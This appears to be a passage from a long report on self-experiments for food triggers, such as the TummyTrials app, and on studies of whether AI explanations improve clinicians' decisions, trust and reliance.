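|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | ordinary | lactose-free | lactose-free | ordinary | lactose-free | ordinary | ordinary | lactose-free |
| Bloating | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Her average score is 5.25 with ordinary milk and 2.75 with lactose-free milk. The app uses a randomization test to see how easily chance could produce this difference. If milk has no effect, her scores would have been the same whichever days the app had picked for ordinary milk. Her scores on the four ordinary-milk days total 21. Of the 70 ways to choose four days out of eight, only two, including the actual one, give a total of at least 21. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is fairly strong evidence that milk makes her bloating worse.

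A wrong assumption about lag can reverse the result. Suppose milk affects her a day late, so she scores 6 on the day after ordinary milk and 2 on every other day. On the same schedule, she would average 3 on days with ordinary milk and 5 on days without it, so milk would seem to relieve the bloating it was causing.

Most people who discussed the framework with its developers said they would trust the results because the data were their own. Their main concerns were confounders, measures that mean little, and mistakes about the timing of effects. In a survey of 60 people, respondents were more likely to stick to an eight-day experiment than a 12-day one, even if its result was less certain.

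### What happened when patients tried it

TummyTrials is a phone app based on this framework. Karkar and colleagues tried it with 15 IBS patients, who each chose to test caffeine, gluten, lactose or the sweetener sorbitol for 12 days. Each day the app told them whether to eat or avoid the food at breakfast. They then ate nothing for three hours and recorded their worst symptoms. Fasting before and after breakfast was meant to keep other meals from affecting the result.

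Twelve of the 15 participants reported following the instructions every day, and 13 found the app less of a burden than their earlier attempts to identify triggers. Most found no evidence that the food they tested was a trigger. This was expected, because the researchers had asked participants to avoid known triggers, and most participants chose foods they doubted were a problem.

But many people took "no evidence" as proof that the food was safe. One was glad because "it means I can eat more things". The test was designed to detect a trigger, not to rule one out, and a 12-day trial could easily miss a modest effect.

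The app could also lead to the opposite mistake. It labelled a p-value below 0.05 as "strong" evidence, below 0.10 as "possible" and below 0.20 as "weak". A harmless food would therefore have up to a one-in-five chance of at least "weak" evidence against it for any one symptom. With three symptoms that varied independently, the chance of this happening for at least one of them could be almost half.

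Delayed symptoms were harder to handle. Some participants with constipation, bloating or gas reported reactions as late as three days after eating a suspect food. The researchers suggest keeping people on the same condition for at least two days in a row, but this leaves fewer periods to compare. If Mrs. Hadley divided 12 days into six two-day periods, there would be only 20 ways to split them evenly between the two conditions. Even a perfect result would have a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, and would just miss the app's cut-off for "strong" evidence. The app also allowed six-day trials, which have the same limitation.

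Participants also got bored with the same breakfast, and one sometimes ate bananas or eggs instead. They knew when they were eating the suspect food, so their expectations could have influenced their ratings. Thirteen of the 15 had at least a bachelor's degree, so other patients might find the process harder. The study tested whether people could complete a self-experiment, not whether the app identified the right foods.

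Later tools allow a wider range of questions. TummyTrials users had wanted to test more foods, such as alcohol and raw vegetables. In *StudyMe*, Zenner, Böttinger and Konigorski (2022) present an app that lets people design their own experiments. Their earlier survey of 272 people had found interest in many health goals and remedies. The trial protocol *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* includes Reflect, a tool that lets people try out general exercise advice to find what works for them.

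Many published self-experiments come from unusually capable people. *Epistemic agency in self-tracking*, a review of people who study their own health, discusses nine articles in which the person collecting the data was also an author. In one, a person with Parkinson's disease tested whether nicotine helped control their involuntary movements.

Self-experiments also suit only some questions. The symptom has to come back often, and the suspected cause has to be something a person can start and stop, with effects that appear and fade quickly. Mrs. Hadley can test milk in eight days, but she can't test whether a follow-up visit would keep her out of hospital, because she can go home from this stay only once, with or without a visit booked.

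## Do explanations lead clinicians to better decisions?

A clinician can fully understand an explanation and still make the same decision as before, or a worse one. Several experiments have compared clinicians' decisions when they saw a prediction with and without an explanation. Accurate predictions often improved decisions, but adding an explanation usually made little further difference and did not reliably keep clinicians from being misled by wrong predictions.

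### Satisfaction, trust, agreement and correct decisions

Suppose Mrs. Hadley's doctor privately puts her risk of readmission at 10%, then sees the model's 30% and the two features behind it. A researcher could measure four things:

- **Satisfaction:** the doctor finds the explanation clear or useful.
- **Trust:** the doctor believes the model is reliable.
- **Agreement:** the doctor's estimate or choice moves toward the model's.
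- **Correct decisions:** the doctor does what is best for Mrs. Hadley, or at least what experts would have done.

The first three are easier to measure than the fourth, and none of them guarantees it. In a 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported that clinicians had more trust or confidence in a system or were more willing to use it. Only 11 reported a positive change in what clinicians did. Those 11 include studies where clinicians accepted more of the AI's recommendations or overrode fewer, which is an improvement only if the recommendations were good.

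Some studies combine their results into one number. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with an AI's dose, then with an explanation as well. In ten cases the team secretly scrambled the explanation, pairing each feature with another feature's contribution. This is a good test of whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or just its presence. But the team measured the effect with a benefit score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician could score better without choosing a better dose.

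An experiment in Vienna shows how far trust and behavior can diverge. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 anesthesia and intensive care doctors to read the charts of 59 critically ill patients. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of surviving with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and then gave a final estimate. The computer's estimates were predefined, though the doctors believed they came from two AI systems. Both supposed systems gave the same estimates, but one also showed a chart of influential factors. Some of the factors were fictional, and the values were random.

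Months later, the doctors who remembered the two systems gave the one with the chart a median of 7 out of 10 for trust, compared with 4 for the other. The chart contained no real information, but it had apparently made the system seem more trustworthy. The doctors had still followed that system's advice no more closely than the other's.

### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure agreement as the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between the clinician's first estimate and the model's that the clinician then closes:

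weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If Mrs. Hadley's doctor first estimates her risk at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. A doctor who ignores the model scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1. The score is negative if the doctor moves away from the model's estimate and above 1 if the doctor moves past it. If the doctor's first estimate matches the model's, the score is undefined because the denominator is zero.

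In Vienna, the median weight doctors gave the model's prediction was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall median was 0.33, but in 30% of cases the doctors did not change their estimate at all, and in the rest they typically moved it about halfway toward the prediction.

The typical shift was only 4 percentage points, but small shifts can matter near a cutoff. Laxar and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each patient should get an intensive care bed or palliative care. Patients whose survival the doctors put at about 51% had an even chance of a bed, and each additional percentage point raised the odds of a bed by 16%. At that rate, raising such a patient's estimate by 4 points would raise the chance of a bed from 50% to about 64%, assuming the doctors based the decision on their estimate.

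A higher weight of advice is better only when the advice is right. Mrs. Hadley's doctor moves from 10% to 20% after seeing the model's estimate of 30%, which is a weight of 0.5. If the best estimate of her risk is 30%, this move halves the doctor's error. If the best estimate is 10%, the move creates an error where there was none. If it is 20%, the move is exactly right, and adopting the model's figure would leave the doctor as far off as before.

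### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance, unlike the weight of advice, depends on whether the clinician or the model was right. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measures it by comparing the clinician's first estimate with the model's. Clinicians under-rely on the model if they ignore it when its estimate was better, and over-rely if they follow it when its estimate was worse. Anything else counts as appropriate reliance.

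In one study, nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician judged fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training data.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
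| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate clearly helped participants. None of the further changes in the last column was statistically significant, but with ten participants the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. When they had the explanation, they relied too little on the model about twice as often as they relied on it too much.

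The explanation made participants slightly more confident in their estimates but did not make them trust the model more. Some participants changed much more than the averages suggest. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

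The participants' training had not covered judging a fetus's age by eye, so they may have deferred to a model more readily than they would in their everyday work.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Supporters often argue that explanations let clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these experiments to test this claim on clinicians. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

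Each participant assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

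Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered nothing. Yet some of them revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician would have had to notice that the heat map highlighted bone, realize that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of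 the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for bias.

The losses were also much larger than the gains. On these averages, predictions without heat maps would do more harm than good if more than about one in five were biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether this difference is real.

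An earlier experiment suggests that a simple explanation may even make bad advice more harmful. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A participant's score for each patient was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug.

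Participants made five choices without help and 12 with a recommendation that they believed came from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Participants scored an average of 0.357 without help. The table shows their scores with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that it was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
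| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules from specialists | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct recommendations did not significantly improve participants' choices, whatever the explanation. Wrong recommendations made the choices worse. Scores were lowest when a wrong recommendation came with the list of four features, about a quarter below what participants scored alone (Cohen's d = 0.28, a small effect). Scores fell least with the prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, which most resemble the explanation a colleague might give. But scores for wrong recommendations did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation, so the experiment does not prove that the feature list was more harmful than wrong advice alone.

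The participants gave little sign of noticing the problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of advice shown with a feature list at 3.48 when the advice was wrong and 3.54 when it was correct, so judging the tool by satisfaction would have revealed almost no difference.

The participants also ignored much good advice. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667, nearly twice the 0.356 that participants averaged with the recommendations. Their caution was reasonable, because Jacobs and colleagues had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants couldn't learn how reliable any one model was. On a ward, staff would see the same model's successes and failures for months.

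### Do clinicians look at the explanation when advice is dangerous?

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues watched 19 intensive care doctors treat a mannequin for simulated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. After they had chosen doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, a screen showed them the doses an AI recommended, some of which were unsafe, alongside four explanations.

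The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but the study was too small to distinguish this increase from chance. The doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

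The doctors afterwards rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

### Comparisons where explanations helped, and where they did not

The same team's larger experiment had already found that explanations did not make the advice more influential. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors used a computer to prescribe fluid and a blood pressure drug for sepsis patients. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the most important features. Compared with what doctors prescribed without advice, the AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour when shown alone and 85 ml per hour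 when shown with the feature list.

Some doctors said that the listed features made no physiological sense. The experiment can't show whether any of the prescriptions were better, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their diagnoses were correct 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

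The most encouraging results come from skin cancer diagnosis. The model in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) gave reasons that closely matched clinicians' own. These explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and confidence, but not their accuracy. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added (d = 0.29). Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

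These explanations may have worked better because a dermatologist can check them. If the software points to an irregular edge, the doctor can look at the mole and see whether the edge is irregular. A doctor who reads that a patient's age contributed strongly to a recommended dose can't check that explanation in the same way.

Explaining a prediction in fluent text does not seem to be enough to improve clinicians' decisions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin diseases by researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia. They compared a prediction alone with predictions explained by similar images, heat maps, or plain-language text written by a large language model. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction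 alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that adding written explanations helped.

### Meta-analyses and reviews

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best summary of such comparisons, though it covers many fields besides medicine. It combined results from 27 articles in which people had to choose between given options. People who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people without help, but only slightly better than people who had predictions alone. The second comparison involved 7,706 participants.

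The less rigorous studies tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation, whether attribution, counterfactual or example-based, made no significant difference, so clinicians' preference for attribution charts in some surveys doesn't show that these charts lead to better decisions.

Reviews limited to medicine find similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, includes 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. A count like this gives a study of ten people the same weight as one of several hundred, and it doesn't show how large the effects were.

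In the same review, trust rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. Some of the falls were desirable because they occurred when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice.

*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) has "meta-analysis" in its subtitle, but it doesn't pool effect sizes into an overall estimate because the tasks and outcomes in its studies were too different.

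### Should software show the explanation by default?

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists, social workers and a case manager. The staff tried a mock-up that showed three invented patients' risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. A LIME chart listed the features behind each prediction.

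The researchers report that participants wanted an explanation more when the prediction differed from their own judgment. One clinician put this most clearly, saying they would click on the explanation if the model rated a patient high risk and they considered the risk moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed with the model. The clinician was guessing about their own behavior based on a static mock-up.

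Still, it fits what developers saw at another clinic. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) describes clinicians who had examined an infant and were confident it had no signs of cerebral palsy. When the AI system estimated the risk at 8%, two of them immediately went back to the 30 seconds of the recording where the system had indicated a higher risk and compared what it had detected with what they had seen.

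Clinicians who open explanations only when they disagree with the model save time, but they will miss errors when they agree with a wrong prediction. Suppose Mrs. Hadley's three admissions had been to a hospital whose records weren't available to the model. The model predicts a 10% risk, and her doctor agrees because she looks well, so the explanation stays unopened. If the screen had shown "No admissions in the past year" beside the 10%, a nurse who knew her might have spotted the error.

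This way of working also depends on the doctor forming an opinion first. A doctor who sees the model's 30% first may drift toward it without noticing a disagreement. Hospitals could ask for the doctor's own estimate before showing the model's, as the Vienna experiment did, but few wards would have time to do this for every patient.

When a doctor and a model disagree, either may be wrong. If the model is right, a good explanation could lead the doctor to reconsider. If the model is wrong, the explanation might expose the mistake, but a plausible list of features could also lead the doctor to abandon a correct decision.

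A compromise is to show everyone a short explanation and keep the details one click away. Cardiologists and other cardiovascular staff favored this in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study. They wanted a SHAP chart by default, with counterfactuals and rules available for doubtful or high-stakes predictions. None of these studies compared clinicians' decisions under the two arrangements, so the case for either rests on what people say they want.

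### Why the results differ

**The quality of the advice** probably matters most. In the 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice they saw was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it will look beneficial, even a persuasive explanation that contains no useful information. The same explanation could do harm in an experiment like the antidepressant study, where a third of the advice was wrong. A study can measure whether clinicians rely on advice appropriately only if it includes both correct and incorrect advice.

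How much clinicians can gain from a model also depends on how accurate they already are. The people judging ultrasound images had an average error two and a half times the model's, so its estimate could help them a lot. Adding an explanation can improve decisions further only if clinicians still ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and if the explanation helps them tell good advice from bad.

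**Time pressure** could explain why many explanations had so little effect. The Vienna doctors had four hours for 59 patients, and by the end they were spending about two and a half minutes on each. Laxar and colleagues suggest that this left little time to question the advice. But the doctors in the sepsis prescribing experiment took 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, and the ultrasound readers took 19.6 seconds with it and 17.2 without, and neither difference was statistically significant. Clinicians may not spend long on an explanation even without time pressure.

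**Simulated cases** leave out much of what clinicians rely on. A doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination, wait an hour to see whether the treatment works, or ask a colleague, and so might catch a bad prediction that fooled someone reading a written case. But volunteers know they are being tested and have no other patients waiting, so they may read explanations more carefully than they would at work.

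**The available actions** are the difference that matters most for Mrs. Hadley. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers set the decision in advance as a choice of diagnosis, drug or dose, and the explanation could only affect how inclined participants were to accept the model's answer. None of the experiments tested whether an explanation could help participants find something useful to do, such as booking a missing visit.

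The HIV staff cared more about this second use. One told Wu and colleagues, "I need something to intervene on", because the patient's viral load already showed who was at risk. Another said that if lack of transport accounted for half of a patient's risk, they would work on that first. This plan is sensible if transport is the cause, which a LIME chart can't establish. Still, the chance of finding a solvable problem is a good reason to open an explanation, and experiments that score only agreement or diagnostic accuracy don't measure whether explanations help staff find one.

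### Has any trial measured the effect on patients?

No trial appears to have isolated the effect of explanations on patients' outcomes. Such a trial would have to give two groups of clinicians the same predictions and treatment options, show explanations to only one group, and compare their patients' outcomes. The experiments above measured clinicians' decisions but not patients' outcomes, and most used written cases, images or a mannequin.

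Researchers have barely begun to study this question for tools closer to everyday care. A 2026 review of AI for bedside scans, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, covered 20 studies. Only two showed explanations to the tool's users, and none tested whether users understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

Trials that compare an AI tool with usual care can't isolate the effect of the explanation. If patients do better, the benefit may come from the prediction, the explanation, the staff training or the extra attention. The published design of the Stanford alert had no list of features, so we can't tell from its results whether adding one would have helped more.

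Nobody has run the right trial, and one reason is probably that it would have to be very large. Suppose that predictions alone lower readmissions among patients like Mrs. Hadley from 30% to 27%, and that adding explanations lowers them to 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that further drop, a trial would need more than 30,000 patients in each group. It would need even more if it randomized whole wards or hospitals instead of individual patients. It probably should randomize that way, because a doctor who learns something from one patient's explanation may use it when treating a patient in the group without explanations.

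## How do role, experience and numeracy change what a person can use?

Explanations affect some clinicians much more than others. If a hospital could predict who would benefit from which explanation, it could tailor the display to each reader. Researchers have looked at whether people's jobs, experience, attitudes and abilities predict these differences, but few of the patterns they found have held up in larger studies.

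### Preferring a display and deciding better with it

People often prefer a display that does not improve their performance. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes a 2026 experiment in which 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with an AI system that explained its decisions in several formats. The clinicians liked and trusted highlighted text most, while decision trees took the least mental effort. The format had no statistically significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. *Optimising data visualisation formats for reporting medication-related care quality indicators* describes a 2026 study of staff in aged care homes, who read tables correctly slightly more often than bar charts (81% against 79%) but liked tables less.

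Tailoring an explanation's format to different groups helps only if the groups do best with different formats. Suppose nurses make the right decision 70% of the time with a chart and 60% with text, while physicians do so 80% of the time with a chart and 75% with text. The chart helps nurses more, but both groups do better with it, so the hospital should show it to everyone.

### Role and specialty

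A reader's role determines what they can do about a prediction, but there is little evidence that it changes which explanation leads to better decisions. In Brown and colleagues' survey, physicians rated explanations as more important than nurses did, but this shows only a difference in preference.

There is also little evidence on specialty. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AICare on 16 clinicians, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. The tool predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. It shows how the patient's risk has changed from visit to visit and which features contributed most, along with a summary written by a language model.

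The obstetrics staff needed AICare's timeline in weeks of pregnancy instead of calendar dates, and one wanted the risk at particular weeks, such as 28 and 34, which is a good reason to adapt the display to the specialty. They also rated its usability only 55 out of 100, while kidney staff at a regional hospital in Xuzhou rated it 72. But kidney staff at the same Beijing hospital as the obstetrics staff rated it 56, so the difference may have more to do with the hospital than the specialty.

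### Do junior clinicians benefit more?

Each participant in the AICare study assessed five patients with the tool and five from a plain summary of the record. The table shows the results by seniority.

| | Without AICare | With AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per patient, 3 juniors | 111 seconds | 75 seconds | 0.13 |
| Time per patient, 9 seniors | 114 seconds | 132 seconds | 0.26 |
| Correct assessments, 3 juniors | 73% | 60% | 0.58 |
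| Correct assessments, 5 seniors | 56% | 80% | 0.25 |

The juniors were about 32% faster with AICare, while the seniors were slightly slower. The seniors explored the record more, hovering over points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors and moving between past and current data about four times as often. These differences in exploration were statistically significant, but none of the changes in speed or accuracy was.

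Three people are too few to support a claim about junior clinicians. If AICare had no effect on speed, all three would work faster with it one time in eight by chance. Their correct assessments fell by only two, from 11 out of 15 to nine.

The three may not all have been junior, which Zhu and colleagues define as having five years' experience or less. All three seem to have come from Xuzhou, where only one of the eight participants fits that definition. The other two were probably the department's two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the 32% may reflect a difference between nurses and doctors.

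Zhu and colleagues warn that junior clinicians may accept AICare's output without checking it. The results are compatible with this, but copying alone would not explain the juniors' 60% accuracy. The model was right about eight of the ten patients, so juniors who always copied it would have scored 80%. Across all 16 participants, AICare reduced reported workload and raised confidence from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, but did not clearly improve accuracy.

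*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) also reports the belief that junior staff need explanations most. The team interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Only two of the 14 linked the need for explanations to experience. One, a nurse with more than 20 years' experience, called junior staff "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". Only three participants had worked for less than ten years, so this is largely a senior view of what juniors need.

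Explanations may plausibly help junior staff more than senior staff, because junior staff are still learning which signs matter. But for the same reason, they may be less able to recognize a bad explanation. Some of the 11 Dutch clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) feared that colleagues who train alongside AI will be less critical of it.

Larger studies of image reading have had mixed results on who benefits from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that trainees, junior doctors and other nonspecialists generally gained the most accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found a similar pattern in several studies, but many had only one reader at a given level of experience. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance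 on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, but found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) also found that less experienced doctors did not benefit more from AI advice. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI advice, which was wrong for five images. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point both for dermatologists with up to five years' experience and for those with more.

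Less experienced readers often have more room to improve, which may explain the gains reported in the reviews. But these studies tested AI assistance as a whole, so they can't show whether less experienced readers benefit more than experienced ones from having the advice explained.

### Familiarity with AI and prior trust

Familiarity with technology is a weak predictor so far. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, neither enjoying technology nor feeling in control of it significantly affected how far dermatologists followed the advice.

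Experience with a particular tool may matter more. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and become less important as users see how well the tool performs. Eleven of their 14 participants said that repeated use, consistent performance or accurate predictions would affect their trust. However, the team interviewed each person only once, about a prototype, so they did not observe this change.

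The evidence on prior trust is better. Küper and colleagues measured dermatologists' general trust in technology by asking how much they agreed with statements such as "Technology is reliable". The more they agreed, the more they trusted the AI and followed its advice. Dermatologists with more years in the field trusted the AI less and followed its advice less.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI were more likely to correct their own mistakes when it was right, but also more likely to abandon correct answers when it was wrong. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how closely they followed the AI's advice, so a hospital could not use trust to predict much about how an individual would respond.

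Most of the missed opportunities came from dermatologists relying too little on the AI. They switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, but kept their own correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. Küper and colleagues suggest helping trusting, less experienced users to spot errors and encouraging experienced doctors to reconsider their first decisions, though the experiment tested neither approach.

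### Numeracy and graph literacy

Numeracy is the ability to work with basic probabilities, percentages and proportions. Graph literacy is the ability to extract and compare information from charts. Researchers usually test both with short questions that have one right answer. Two invented examples show the difference:

- **Numeracy:** A model predicts a 30% risk of readmission for each of 200 patients. If it is well calibrated, about how many will return? (60)
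- **Graph literacy:** The vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 10%. Mrs. Hadley's bar reaches 30% and the average patient's reaches 12%, so hers is ten times as tall. How many times the average is her risk? (2.5)

In *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption*, Yao, Dunn Lopez and colleagues (2023) found only a weak correlation between numeracy and the ability to read charts in a sample of 203 American nurses (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who are good with numbers will also read charts well.

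Numeracy and graph literacy both affect how well people understand health data. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of home care nurses in which those with low numeracy and low graph literacy understood less in every format, so changing the format may not be enough to help them. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, a review of the public's understanding of health risks, reports that people with high graph literacy draw more complex conclusions from line graphs and bar charts.

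Graph literacy may matter more than numeracy. Durand, Yen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph literacy matters*, surveyed 436 adults on Medicaid, the American insurance program for people with low incomes. Graph literacy predicted how well they understood cancer risks in tables, bar charts and arrays of icons, but numeracy did not. However, the survey tested people's graph literacy but only asked them to rate their own numeracy, and this weaker measure may be why numeracy did not predict understanding.

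More than half of the aged care staff misread complex plots that showed confidence intervals and the size of each home. Giving everyone a simpler chart would probably help more than testing staff to find those who can read the complex one.

### A trial of displays matched to the reader

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct test of tailoring display format to graph literacy. An earlier experiment with 60 nurses had suggested that those with low graph literacy worked fastest with text, those with medium scores with tables, and those with high scores with graphs. The team then designed a randomized trial large enough to check this pattern.

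The 203 nurses updated care plans for two invented patients over three simulated shifts. Software recommended changes to the plans in text, sometimes with a table or graph showing the expected results of accepting or rejecting the advice. In the tailored group, nurses who had scored 10 or below on a 13-question graph literacy test got text alone, those who had scored 11 got text with a table, and those who had scored 12 or 13 got text with a graph.

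| Display | Nurses | Average time | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55 | 17.8 minutes | 90% |
| Text and table | 54 | 20.5 minutes | 90% |
| Text and graph | 48 | 22.9 minutes | 88% |
| Matched to graph literacy | 46 | 21.9 minutes | 87% |

Tailoring did not make nurses faster or more likely to adopt the recommendations. Nurses were fastest on average with text alone, but the difference from tailoring was not significant at the trial's cutoff of 0.016 (p = 0.04).

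The test may not have been precise enough to distinguish between nurses whose scores differed by one point. Its published reliability and the spread of scores imply a typical measurement error of about 0.9 points, so many nurses could have received a different display if they had taken the test on another day. Tailoring also had little room to raise adoption, because nurses adopted about 90% of recommendations with every display.

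One result did match the earlier experiment. Nurses with low graph literacy took about 50% longer with graphs than with text (p = 0.01). This was one of six exploratory comparisons and would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for testing six. Still, because it appeared in both studies, it is a reasonable argument for offering a plain-text version. Nurses with high graph literacy did not get a comparable benefit from graphs.

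Subgroup findings in small studies often fail in this way because each group contains few people, so one unusual person can move its average. Also, the more characteristics researchers use to divide participants, the more likely they are to find a false link by chance, as with the food diaries.

### Need for cognition and deciding first

Need for cognition is the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. Küper and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on practicing dermatologists' trust in an AI or reliance on it. However, the dermatologists saw the AI's advice without an explanation. They also all made a decision before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first helped.

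*To Trust or to Think* (2021) did test this, but with 199 American adults recruited online rather than health workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think about the advice before accepting it.

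On questions where the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, 27% with cognitive forcing, and 49% with no AI. Cognitive forcing therefore reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it, and it made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence that deciding before seeing the advice works better than having to wait for it.

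The experiment also shows that preference is a poor basis for tailoring. Participants with a high need for cognition caught more of the AI's errors with cognitive forcing but trusted and liked those designs less, so giving them the display they preferred would have led them to miss more errors.

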